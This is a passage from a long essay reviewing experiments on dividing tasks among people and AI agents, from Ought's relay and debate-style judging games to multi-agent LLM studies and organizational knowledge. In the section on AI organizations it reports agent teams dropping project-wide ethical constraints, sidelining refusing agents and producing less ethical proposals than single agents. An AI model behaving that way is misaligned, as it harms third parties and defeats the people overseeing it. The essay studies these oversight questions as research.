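The longest chain, with 41 players, did get a fair trial. The players were counting "pandigital step numbers", in which neighboring digits differ by one and every digit from 0 to 9 appears. Their program used ten yes-or-no flags to record which digits a number had used, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as unused, and the bug was still there when the last player finished. Each player had ten minutes to understand both the mathematics and a growing program, which left little time to question a line someone else had written. On another problem, a chain of 13 attempts produced an answer that was off by 0.00000001.

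Players invented ways to save each other time. They labeled notes with square brackets and struck out text to show newcomers what to read and what to skip. Some spent their turn tidying the document or restating the problem in simpler words. Others wrote tests for finished pieces, or kept a list of which tasks were ready to start and which were still too vague.

Ought (2018) also noticed that players needed several attempts to learn how to be useful. At first they tried to get as far as possible in their own turn, instead of making the small contribution the team needed and leaving the next player better placed. Skill varied so much that some players couldn't have solved the problems alone either.

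### Disagreement over the relay

Wentworth heard about the relay from a participant, who said the notes were mostly useless and people kept repeating work until one player, usually the same one, ignored the document and solved the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth thought anyone familiar with real companies would expect this failure, and that the story basically matched Ought's own account. It matches only in part, since on a problem called Prize Strings the players quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer. Wentworth also recalled turns of about five minutes, but they lasted ten.

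Wentworth remembers telling Christiano in the summer of 2019 that Ought's experiments would fail, but the relay had already ended in November 2018. Shah made his prediction before anyone had played. He considered a puzzle about cubes that Shlegeris expected to need about five hours to solve alone, and guessed that a relay would take more than 50 times as long, or over 250 hours and 1,500 players. He thought the relay might never succeed unless some player could solve the puzzle alone in ten minutes. He was more hopeful about a 45-minute problem, although he could imagine the fifth player working out the answer and ignoring the first four.

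That is close to what Wentworth's informant described, but Shah didn't conclude that decomposition fails. He expected good strategies to take a long time to develop, and he would have been much more optimistic about 30-minute turns. The relay was also too small to test his figure of 50 times the solo time. At that rate, a 45-minute problem needs 37.5 hours, or 225 turns, which is more than five times the length of the longest chain.

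Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is "probably" less efficient than working alone. They made no rigorous comparison, and Goldhaber later said he couldn't tell whether to blame the problems, the teams or the software.

One player recalled that some turns began with a ten-page document and no clear next step. Reading it took the whole ten minutes, much as the earlier note-passing calculation would predict. The player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job. For a problem about primes, the job was to write a fast test of whether a number is prime, which fit into one turn and required no understanding of the rest. Bugs were harder because finding one often meant understanding both the problem and the code. A short turn could therefore be enough once someone had defined a self-contained job, but defining one required a broader understanding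 of the problem than most players had time to form.

### Trees of readers and judges

Ought's other website, Mosaic, was closer to HCH. Each participant saw one question from a tree and could answer it or ask subquestions. In late 2018, groups of seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations met online for seven one-hour sessions. They mostly worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, and usually had 90 seconds per turn. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours, so the groups finished only a few.

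Ought thought the 90-second limit caused needless panic and planned to replace it with a limit on the number of characters each person could read and write. Its staff had expected a human manager to assign the turns, but this proved too difficult, so a program did it. Colleagues in a firm have months to settle their working habits, but the participants had not agreed, for example, on whether someone with time left over should return it or use it all on the same question.

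In March 2019, Ought stopped asking people to produce answers this way, because any interesting task needed an enormous tree, and asked them to check answers instead. In the game described in Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), a judge who could read at most 650 characters had to decide what a critic thought of a music album. Two experts had read the whole review. One was trying to deceive the judge, but neither could misquote the review. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question produced two competing answers, and a different judge had to choose between them under the same rules.

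By October, more than 60 participants were putting in a total of over 150 hours a week. Ought had hoped that players would discover good strategies by trying to win, but many of their strategies suited only this game. Ought concluded that a few people would have to work out strategies with concentrated effort. One tree grew to 42 subquestions and 195 assignments, shared among 22 people, and still had no answer after two months. Ought acknowledged that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

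Ought's last published experiment (2020) was simpler. One expert made a claim about a film review and supported it with subclaims and quotes, while another expert picked quotes against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely that step was to hold. An argument passed only if every step passed. The analysis covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
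|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of an argument with subclaims and quotes | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the cutoffs for passing a step after seeing the data. With a different reasonable cutoff, accuracy in the bottom row falls to 59 percent, compared with 51 percent for rejecting every claim. The results also don't show that adding subclaims helped.

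In one case, the judges accepted a false claim that a film featured high-school activists, supported by quotes that called the characters "kids" and "brats". The rest of the review made it clear that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but this evidence was scattered over a text of perhaps 5,000 characters, and a rebuttal had room for only 200. Under one setting of the cutoffs, nine false claims passed, and in eight of those cases the judges failed to notice that key evidence was missing. They had not seen the full reviews, which made such gaps difficult to notice.

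Larger arguments would also need more reliable judges, because each added step increases the risk of rejecting a sound argument.

The experiment is evidence that people who see only one fragment can catch some bad arguments. It doesn't show whether people can divide a hard problem, because Ought's employees wrote the claims and the arguments, and chose claims that suited a tree of this depth. Ought ended this line of work at the end of 2019 and built Elicit, a tool for forecasters.

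### Crowds with fixed plans

Programmers have done better with fragments when someone else divided the program. In *Crowdsourced Behavior-Driven Development*, a 2019 study of microtask programming, a client designed the overall structure and transient workers wrote short, self-contained pieces. Nine people wrote 216 lines of code and 397 lines of tests in 21 hours. They still had to learn about each function before they could add to it.

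*Large-Scale Microtask Programming* (2020) summarizes a controlled experiment in which 28 developers received either ordinary programming tasks or microtasks. Those given microtasks were ready to contribute 3.7 times faster, but the comparison left out the effort of designing the microtasks. The telecommunications company NTT then used the method to build a web application of about 8,000 lines. According to *Can Microtask Programming Work in Industry?* (2020), NTT's developers needed less knowledge of the project, but reviewing their work took longer than usual. NTT also benefited from having developers whose job was to manage the microtasks.

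Turkomatic, an earlier system, asked crowd workers to split the tasks themselves. According to student notes on the study in 1Cademy's *Crowdsourcing Workflows*, unsupervised workers had trouble planning, but they succeeded at a range of tasks when more knowledgeable workers joined and the person who requested the work could edit it along the way.

A good fixed plan can save a lot of time. In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams* (2014), Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues gave hired experts a fixed sequence of linked tasks. These teams took about 13 hours, while teams that managed themselves took nearly 24.

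But fixed plans worked badly when the goal was unclear. *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein, 2018) followed 22 workers in six teams building websites under fixed workflows. The workflows helped them coordinate but often stopped them from changing course. According to 1Cademy's summary, *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting*, workers could see a better option and still be unable to take it. Because each step was meant to be done alone, workers also tended to focus on their own step and lose sight of the product.

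### Flash organizations

The same research group had this problem in its own pilots, where teams with fixed workflows kept failing at open-ended goals. *Flash Organizations* (Valentine, Retelny and colleagues, 2017) therefore gave crowds some of the structure of a company. Workers had roles, such as interface designer, within teams and a hierarchy, and they could talk in a shared chat. Anyone could copy the current plan, edit it and send the changes to the level above for approval.

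Three leaders from outside the research group each had six weeks and a budget. A medical student wanted an app for reporting injuries from an ambulance, a group of game makers wanted a storytelling card game, and an employee of the consulting firm Accenture wanted a website for planning workshops. Altogether they used 93 workers, who completed 639 tasks in 3,261 hours for about $89,000. The leaders were satisfied with all three products, which outside experts rated acceptable.

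The plans changed 566 times. Tests showed that the ambulance app didn't suit severe injuries, so its leader sketched a new design and the team leads added 15 tasks. Twelve poets wrote separately for the card game, and its leaders later hired another poet to give the cards a consistent tone. The workshop website fell behind schedule, and its teams agreed on a less ambitious version. To work from a fixed plan, the leaders would have had to anticipate all of these problems.

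Team leads, in the middle of the hierarchy, proposed 68 percent of the changes. The counts for each organization imply that the three leaders proposed 22 percent and ordinary workers 9 percent, although these two figures are reversed in the paper's text. So the right to change the plan was most useful to people who could see more than their own task.

Valentine and colleagues had no control group and claimed only that crowds could do such work. Their workers also kept much of what Relay had removed. The median task lasted three hours, and leaders rehired past workers, which restored some memory and shared background.

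### The missing overview

Working with strangers seems to have done the least harm, since the flash organizations hired most of their workers within minutes and still met their goals. Losing memory did more harm, but mainly when a person had to reconstruct the whole problem before contributing. The microtask programmers and the relay player who wrote the prime test managed with very little memory.

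The groups were probably hurt most by lacking someone who kept an overview throughout and could divide the work, then divide it differently. Relay had no such person, and in the fixed workflows nobody had the power to act on what they saw. The studies differ in pay, tasks and length of turn, so this explanation needs a direct test. The missing overview also matters more for AI than the relay's reading delays do, because models read quickly but no call in a bare tree has an overview of the whole task.

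Nobody has run the experiment that would separate these explanations. It would start with programmers who have each solved similar problems alone, and assign them at random to four groups:

- Solo programmers, who provide the baseline.
- An untrained relay with ten-minute turns, like Ought's.
- A relay whose players have practiced an agreed protocol for 20 hours. Every turn ends with a self-contained next step and a test for finished code, and every fifth player only tidies the notes.
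- The same trained relay with one coordinator who stays throughout, writes no code and can change the plan.

A relay group given twenty new 45-minute problems, and up to 50 times the solo time for each, would need at most 750 hours. Ought's participants worked that many hours in total every five weeks in 2019. If training alone brought the relay close to the solo time, Shah would be right that the original players mainly lacked a protocol. If only the group with a coordinator improved, the lack of an overview would be the better explanation. If both trained groups still needed dozens of times as long as one person, Wentworth's reading would be much harder to dismiss.

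## Tests with language models that divide the work

### A million moves without a mistake

Language models have completed a relay about 25,000 times as long as the longest one in Ought's experiment. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested their system MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models that wrote out the whole solution themselves failed with more than five or six disks.

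MAKER uses fresh calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, for every move. Each call receives the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returns its move and the new position, which go to the next call. The calls form a chain without branches and keep no memory of earlier work, which they don't need because the position of the disks shows the full state of the puzzle.

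Several calls attempt each move, and MAKER accepts an answer once it is k votes ahead of every other. If each call is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to a single rival answer, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If calls make one mistake in 1,000 moves, a chain of about a million moves without voting would contain about 1,000 mistakes. Requiring a two-vote lead for each move would give a 35 percent chance of finishing without a mistake, and a three-vote lead would raise that to 99.9 percent. If calls made one mistake in 100 moves, a four-vote lead would still give a 99 percent chance. MAKER required a three-vote lead and made no mistakes.

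Voting also requires each call to make only a few moves, because two calls that each make 100 moves will often disagree somewhere. By the researchers' formula, at an error rate of 1 percent, giving each call 100 moves roughly doubles the cost of the run, and giving it 1,000 multiplies the cost by thousands.

Copies of one model usually make the same mistakes, which voting would not correct, but here most mistakes were random. When Meyerson and colleagues ran 10,000 sampled moves twice, no move went wrong both times. MAKER also discarded badly formatted answers and those longer than 750 tokens, since both were signs of confused reasoning. One move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

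MAKER's run is the easy case for a tree because the researchers supplied the strategy. Each call had one correct answer, and a program could tell whether two answers matched. Unlike Ought's players, MAKER's calls never had to work out what the next self-contained job should be. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution from insight and say they tested only execution. They also acknowledge that a short computer program solves the puzzle, so the run doesn't show that a chain of calls beats one agent with ordinary tools. In a preliminary experiment, they had calls propose and vote on ways to split the multiplication of large numbers. The results were promising, but people have long known how to split multiplication.

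### Models that call themselves

A recursive language model must itself decide how to divide a long input. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the input as a variable in a Python session. The top call sees only the input's length, a short opening passage and instructions for reaching the rest. It then writes code that might print a sample, cut the text into pieces and send each piece to a fresh call with a question. The code stores the answers in other variables, and the top call sees only a shortened printout before it writes more code.

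The variables work like the pointers in Ought's designs. They also avoid the earlier limit on a tree's width, which assumed that a parent must read every answer it combines. Code can count 10,000 one-word answers without the top call reading any of them.

The table gives scores out of 100, with GPT-5 as the top model and the cheaper GPT-5 mini answering the calls below it. CodeQA asks questions about a collection of program files, and BrowseComp-Plus requires facts from several of 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires classifying nearly every line of the input and combining the results, while OOLONG-Pairs requires comparing nearly every pair of entries. The coding agent in the second column is OpenCode, which also runs GPT-5 and receives the input in a file.

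| Test and input length in tokens | One GPT-5 call | Coding agent with a file | Recursive model, no sub-calls | One level of sub-calls | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA, 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, 6 to 11 million | 0.0 | 94.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| OOLONG, 131,000 | 44.0 | 52.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs, 32,000 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

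GPT-5 can read 272,000 tokens at once, so the input for BrowseComp-Plus does not fit in a single call. On that test and on CodeQA, nearly all the improvement came from keeping the input outside the context, since the recursive model did almost as well without sub-calls. The coding agent did slightly better still.

Dividing the work mattered on the two OOLONG tests, where the input fits in one context but the answer depends on almost all of it. The model could use sub-calls to classify each line by meaning, but without them it searched for keywords instead. These results come from only 50 OOLONG tasks and 20 OOLONG-Pairs queries, but the gap on the second test is too large to be chance. On OOLONG, one level of sub-calls cost an average of 43 cents per task, compared with 14 cents for the single call.

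Deeper trees helped GPT-5 on these tests but hurt Qwen3-Coder, a weaker model. When Qwen3-Coder handled every call, its OOLONG score fell from 48 with one level of sub-calls to 26 with two. It often wrote faulty code, and a call that divides its task badly spoils the work of every call below it.

A further experiment tested whether the model could find a good division. LongCoT-mini is a set of problems made of many interdependent parts. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7 percent of them alone, 50.6 percent as a recursive model, and 65.6 percent when Zhang and colleagues added hints about how to split the problems. The results varied widely by subject. In chess, recursion raised the score from 36.6 to 93.0 percent even without hints. In mathematics, recursion lowered the score from 26.0 to 5.6 percent, but adding hints raised it to 32.0. In computer science, the score fell from 40.4 to 11.0 percent without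 hints and rose to 46.0 with them. The results in mathematics and computer science support Wentworth's view that good ways of dividing a problem are scarce, at least for that model, since it needed hints to do better than it did with no division at all.

These systems differ from bare trees because the top call keeps a record of its own steps and the variables last until the end, although the sub-calls keep nothing. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies a stricter design, in which the running model receives only the text of its own subproblem and returns only the answer to its parent. This design is close to plain HCH, except that the models have learned to work this way.

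### One agent against several on the same budget

A team may score higher than one agent only because it did more computing. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, therefore gave single agents and teams the same tools, instructions and total number of reasoning tokens. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and four kinds of team. In the simplest, agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In the other three, a coordinator directed the agents, the agents debated as equals, or both.

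| Test | Single agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | +81% | +57% |
| Searching web documents | 31.8 | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9 | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2 | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8 | −39% | −70% |

The effect averaged −0.3 percent across all the tests and kinds of team. The financial questions suited a team because one agent could read company filings while another read the news and a third looked at operations. In Minecraft, one agent could make a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone to the crafting grid and crafting it. A coordinated team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which everyone could already see, before a third did the only necessary work.

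The agents in a team used up their token budget talking to each other. A single agent took about seven turns per task, while a team with both a coordinator and debate took 44 with the same average budget of 4,800 tokens. The researchers' formula predicts 157 turns for ten agents, which would leave about 31 tokens per turn, compared with 667 for the single agent. Agents that work for days have far larger budgets, so they may lose less from talking.

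In the study's best-known figures, Kim and colleagues report that separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These figures, which are easy to misread, estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused. Separate agents failed 63.0 percent of tasks and single agents 53.4 percent, so the failure rate was only 1.2 times as high for separate agents. The error figures also did not significantly predict a team's score once the analysis accounted for other measures of coordination.

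A coordinator did help with one kind of mistake that matters for trees, in which agents leave out a fact that they have already established and now need. Single agents made this mistake in 16 to 25 percent of cases, separate agents in 24 percent, and agents with a coordinator in 8 percent. This fits the experiments with human crowds, in which groups did badly when nobody kept an overview.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could solve about 45 percent of the tasks. This result held up best in their statistical checks, though the office tasks were a partial exception. It is mildly encouraging for oversight, since people want trees for questions that a single call usually gets wrong. When teams with a coordinator searched web documents, a strong model was more useful among the helpers than as the coordinator, which is relevant to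 supervisors who know less than their helpers.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, explain why one agent should often win. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that the members of a team pass on. The messages are made from C, so they can't contain more information about Y than C does:

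I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Anything a team could conclude from its messages, a single agent could conclude too, because it could write the same messages to itself.

The argument assumes that the agent makes perfect use of what it sees. If its recall gets worse in a long context, a team that filters the material may do better. The argument also requires C to fit in one context, but trees are meant for cases where it doesn't. The argument therefore doesn't conflict with the success of recursive models on inputs of several million tokens.

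Tran and Kiela tested the argument on questions that require several facts in sequence, giving a single agent and teams of agents equal numbers of thinking tokens. The single agent had the best score, or one statistically indistinguishable from the best, at every budget except the smallest. With that budget of 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, it averaged 29 percent, compared with 36 percent for a team that worked through the steps in order. With 500 tokens, it averaged 39 percent and the team about 38. One of their tests was MuSiQue, on which Wang and colleagues' company hierarchy had beaten a single agent. The hierarchy was allowed more tokens, which may explain much of its lead.

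A more recent study, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), looked at larger teams building software. It reports that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose again in larger teams. Token use measures efficiency, so this result doesn't show that eight agents write the best software.

### What gets lost between agents

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied how teams go wrong by reading the records of their work. They used seven common systems and sorted the failures into 14 types, with the help of six expert annotators. In the latest version, which covers 1,642 records, the failures fall into three groups:

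- About 44 percent concern the design of the system or the specification of the task, as when an agent disobeys its instructions.
- About 32 percent arise between agents, as when one ignores what another has told it or doesn't ask about an unclear request.
- About 24 percent concern checking the result.

The shares were 42, 37 and 21 percent in earlier versions, so their order matters more than the exact numbers. The largest group includes both badly designed roles and models that ignore clear instructions. A better organization chart can fix the first problem but may not help with the second.

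*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the systems Cemri and colleagues studied all had a coordinator and a common workspace. When agents keep their information private, further failures appear. For example, an agent may never discover that another one has the ability it needs. A bare tree is more like these private teams, so the shares that Cemri and colleagues found probably understate what its calls would lose through isolation.

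Teams can also fail to respect the limits that the person in charge wanted. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave single agents and teams twelve tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethical ones. Ten were consulting jobs based on US agencies' actions against companies. Another was to build a news recommender to maximize views, using data in which false articles were more popular.

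The teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. With Claude Opus 4.1, the single agent scored 2.9 points higher on ethics than the team, on a seven-point scale. Single agents refused more often, but a gap of 2.3 points remained after the researchers excluded refusals. Human raters who didn't know which system had written a proposal found the same difference.

Shen and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the division of work. Agents focused on their own subproblems and dropped project-wide constraints. When some agents refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them, and the agent writing the final proposal received messages only from those who had cooperated. Simple reviews by other agents did not close the gap. The researchers chose tasks with a built-in conflict, so the result doesn't show that every team behaves worse. But each agent was a copy of the model that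 behaved better alone, which casts serious doubt on the hope that a tree will be safe if every call in it is aligned.

### The engineers' dispute

In June 2025, two companies that build agents gave opposite advice. Anthropic's *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* describes a lead agent that sends helpers to search in parallel. It says that "the essence of search is compression" and that each helper condenses what it finds for the lead agent. Anthropic recommended this design for questions with several independent lines of inquiry. Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, argued in "Don't Build Multi-Agents" that every action involves unstated decisions, so agents that can't see each other's full history will make conflicting decisions.

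Anthropic's multi-agent system scored 90.2 percent higher than a single agent on Anthropic's own research tasks. But ZenML's *Building Production Multi Agent Research Systems with Claude*, a summary of Anthropic's account, adds that the number of tokens used explained 80 percent of the variation in performance, and that the system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Much of the advantage may therefore have come from using more tokens. The system was still useful, because parallel helpers are a practical way to use more tokens than one context can hold. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) had doubted that several prompts were worth the trouble when one good prompt usually works, but wrote that Anthropic's account had changed his mind.

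The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest, because they concern different work. Findings from helpers that search don't have to fit together, but helpers that write parts of one program have to make matching choices. The equal-budget tests show the same pattern, with large gains in financial research and small losses in fixing software.

Anthropic has since added ways around Cognition's objection, such as forks in Claude Code, which inherit the parent's conversation, and messages between sessions. The larger agent teams of 2026 also share work in progress. The agents that formalized Fermat's last theorem shared a graph of statements. In the software team that Shen and colleagues built, a project manager hands out tickets, and all the programmers work in one codebase and approve each other's changes. An agent on this team can open a colleague's file to see what they decided,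 which a call in a bare tree cannot do.

### Three claims that need different evidence

People who cite these results often treat three claims as one: that trees work, that they beat a single long-running agent, and that they work without memory.

There is good evidence that trees work on some tasks. MAKER carried out a known plan without a mistake, and recursive models found useful ways to divide very long inputs. In both cases the researchers could check the results against correct answers. The tests provide much less evidence that trees work on questions no supervisor can check.

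The evidence that trees beat one long-running agent is mixed. A tree has a clear advantage when the material is too large for one context or when many parts need separate attention, as in OOLONG-Pairs. But a coding agent with a file matched the recursive model on two of its four tests, and a single agent won easily when each step depended on the one before. Most of these comparisons used models from 2025 and tasks that take minutes. Today's agents can work on one project for much longer. This could shift the advantage either way, because a longer project gives a single agent more to remember but also creates more decisions for a team to keep consistent.

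The claim that trees work without memory has the least support. MAKER's calls needed no memory because the position of the disks contained everything relevant. The recursive models kept their variables, and the teams that wrote software or proofs kept a shared record.

A direct test would give the same model, tools and total number of tokens to three arrangements: one agent that keeps its own notes, a tree with a shared store, and a tree whose calls keep nothing. The projects would have to be too long for one context and have results that experts can judge, such as adding a large feature to an existing program. In half of the runs an expert would supply the division of work, and in the other half the model would have to work it out. If the tree without memory matched the other two only when it had the expert's plan, memory would matter mainly for discovering how to divide the work. If it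 did worse even with the plan, its calls would be losing facts that the expert had not known to ask for, like the special tubing in the pump purchase.

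## Whether broad training can stand in for years on the job

The buyer in the pump purchase had worked at the hospital for eleven years. A model call has no experience there, though its training probably covers more pharmacology, contract law and statistics than she knows. How far that training makes up for the missing years depends on what knowledge the job needs and whether a call can get it.

| Kind of knowledge | Example from the pump purchase | Where a worker holds it | Where a call holds it |
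|---|---|---|---|
| General | Batteries lose capacity with age | Memory, from school and daily life | Trained weights |
| Professional | How to compare costs over a product's life | Memory, from training and earlier jobs | Trained weights |
| Particular to the organization | The maker of pump B once took four months to deliver spare parts | Memory, colleagues and files | Nowhere, unless a prompt or pointer supplies it |
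| Particular to the case | Half of the old pumps only need new batteries | Conversations and notes about this purchase | The question and whatever its pointers lead to |

Developers could also train a model on the hospital's own files, but they would have to retrain it as the hospital changed. Public software projects are an exception, because a model may have read their history during its ordinary training.

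### Know-how that nobody has written down

Some of the buyer's knowledge is tacit. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, summed up the idea of tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) as "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was cycling. A cyclist who starts to tip to one side steers toward that side, and the curve that balances the lean has a radius of

r = v² / (g tan φ),

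where v is the speed, φ is the angle of lean and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 meters per second and a lean of five degrees, the radius is about 29 meters. Cyclists get this roughly right without knowing the formula, and a beginner who has memorized it still falls off.

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), divided tacit knowledge by the reason it stays unspoken:

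- People could write down relational tacit knowledge but haven't, because they keep it secret, find it too obvious to mention or don't realize that anyone needs it.
- Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body. A physicist can write down the formula for balance, but a rider still has to practice.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community and changes with it, like the unwritten rules of cycling in one city's traffic. Collins thought people could learn it only by taking part in that community.

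In the early 1970s Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new type of gas laser. None succeeded from written sources alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. For example, one electrical lead had to be short, but early builders didn't know this mattered, so they couldn't have mentioned it in a report.

Liu counts tacit knowledge among the foundations that groups of AI agents lack, since their collective knowledge is held in prompts, logs and shared stores. This leaves out what the models have learned. They learned to write a tactful refusal or a readable proof from a vast number of examples, without a complete set of rules, which is closer to an apprenticeship than to reading a manual. A call therefore has plenty of general and professional tacit knowledge, including some that Collins would call collective. It lacks a similar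 supply of examples from one particular hospital. It also can't handle a pump, and handling one is how the nurse noticed that the two kinds of tubing look alike.

### Skill that stays behind when people move

If professional skill were all that mattered, an expert would perform equally well anywhere. Robert Huckman and Gary Pisano tested this in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (2006), using heart surgeons who operated at several hospitals during the same period. Their data covered 38,577 bypass operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals in Pennsylvania in 1994 and 1995. In simplified form, they estimated

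risk of death = patient's own risk − b₁ × (surgeon's recent operations at this hospital) − b₂ × (surgeon's recent operations elsewhere).

If practice at one hospital helped equally at every other, b₁ and b₂ would be the same. Huckman and Pisano found that a surgeon's results at a hospital improved significantly with more operations there, but not with more operations elsewhere. If a surgeon does 40 operations at one hospital and five at another, her results at the second depend on those five, not all 45. This wasn't an experiment, because the surgeons chose where to operate. Preliminary evidence suggested that familiarity with a hospital's staff and ways of working explained the difference.

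Boris Groysberg and his colleagues found something similar among stock analysts. *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (2004) followed 1,052 analysts at 78 US investment banks between 1988 and 1996, all of whom clients had voted into an annual ranking. After stars changed banks, their performance fell by about 20 percent on average and had not recovered five years later. *Can They Take It With Them?* (2008), by Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda, found the largest declines among stars who moved alone or to banks with weaker resources. Those who moved with teammates, or to banks with stronger resources, showed no significant decline. Clients' votes partly measure reputation, but a bank's name alone wouldn't explain why moving with teammates helped.

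In this respect, a tree of copies is like a team that always moves together. Ten strangers form 45 pairs, and if each pair needs five hours to learn what they each mean by "urgent" or "finished", the team spends 225 hours on this. Copies of one model don't need this time, because they all learned the same concepts in training. They still have to learn about the project, which was Byrnes's concern.

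Shared concepts can also cause correlated errors. If the hospital's incident reports use "critical" for any device that needs replacing within the hour, every leaf would probably take the word in its usual sense. A new employee might make the same mistake, but a colleague would correct her in the first week.

### Tests against other outsiders

The best way to test professional knowledge on its own is to compare a model with people who are also new to the organization. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) reported a test of this kind by Mercor, a company that hires professionals to train and evaluate AI models. Twelve licensed junior accountants did simplified versions of Mercor's accounting tasks and averaged about 37 percent. Most of their attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. On four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 was fully correct in all 20 attempts and never took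 longer than ten minutes. Eighteen months earlier, the best models had scored below the average accountant.

The tasks were well defined, so neither side needed to know a particular company's habits. Broad training can already replace several years of professional experience on work like this.

Results are less favorable on freelance projects. The Remote Labor Index, a test that includes architecture, animation, data analysis and web design, measures how often an AI agent's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached this standard on 15.8 percent of projects, up from 2.5 percent for the best agent when the test first appeared. Freelancers are also outsiders and seldom have years of experience with a client. So when a model does worse than a professional, it may lack ordinary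 skill, which a file of company history wouldn't provide.

### Giving a coding agent the project's rules

In software projects, researchers can test organizational knowledge separately by giving it to an agent or taking it away. Many projects now describe their conventions, commands and structure in a context file, like the standing instructions that Claude Code's helpers load. *Agent READMEs* (2025) calls such files an agent's "persistent long-term memory", though one of its examples is only 21 lines long.

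Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, gave four coding agents 138 tasks from 12 little-known Python projects, with and without context files written by the projects' developers. The developers' files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4 percent and increased costs by up to 19 percent. Files written by the models lowered the success rate by 2 percent and increased costs by 23 percent. Neither change in success rate was statistically significant.

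The agents followed the files. They used the Python tool uv an average of 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But overviews of the code did not help them reach the relevant files in fewer steps. A capable agent can find its way around a well-organized project by looking through it.

Khatri (2026) found much the same in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, a smaller study of 17 tasks from three projects. Claude Code passed 53 percent of its runs without a context file and 56 percent with one, while OpenAI's agent Codex passed 59 percent without and 57 percent with. Khatri examined the runs that had nearly passed and attributed their failures to a lack of skill. The study had a 43 percent chance of missing even a 30-point effect.

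Khatri's distinction between skill and local knowledge is also less clear than it looks. In one near miss, the agent requested a new login token after the old one had failed, but the developers wanted the program to renew the token in advance. Khatri called this a choice of design pattern, but a longtime member of the team might have known which pattern the others preferred. One of Khatri's context files included a useful local fact, that the full set of tests took over 20 minutes. With that file in its prompt, Claude ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 23 percent sooner, though the comparison covered only a handful of tasks.

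Neither study gave agents the kind of job in which an insider's knowledge matters most. Gloaguen and colleagues found that many of the original requests were too vague to test and some were empty, so they had a model rewrite each one as a precise specification, using the developers' actual solution. An employee who receives a one-line request has to know what the team would want, but the rewritten request included that information. Gloaguen and colleagues also removed the record of past changes. Their context files averaged 641 words, for projects that averaged more than 3,000 files. The experiments therefore show that a short guide adds little to a clearly specified task, but they did not test how much years of history would help with a vague one.

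*Skill Issue* (2026) came closer to using that history. It tested two automatic methods that refine guides for coding agents by trying the guides on tasks made from a project's past changes. The guides raised the success rate by 4.9 and 0.1 percentage points, but the test was too small to distinguish either gain from chance. However, a maintainer of one project found knowledge in the guides that was otherwise available only by reading the project's history. Agents with the guides also finished sooner and at lower cost.

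### Learning from material in the prompt

A call that receives the right documents still has to learn from them. *CL-bench* (2026) tests this with 500 sets of material containing knowledge that its tasks require but models are unlikely to have learned in training. GPT-5.1, the best model at the time, solved 23.7 percent of the 1,899 tasks.

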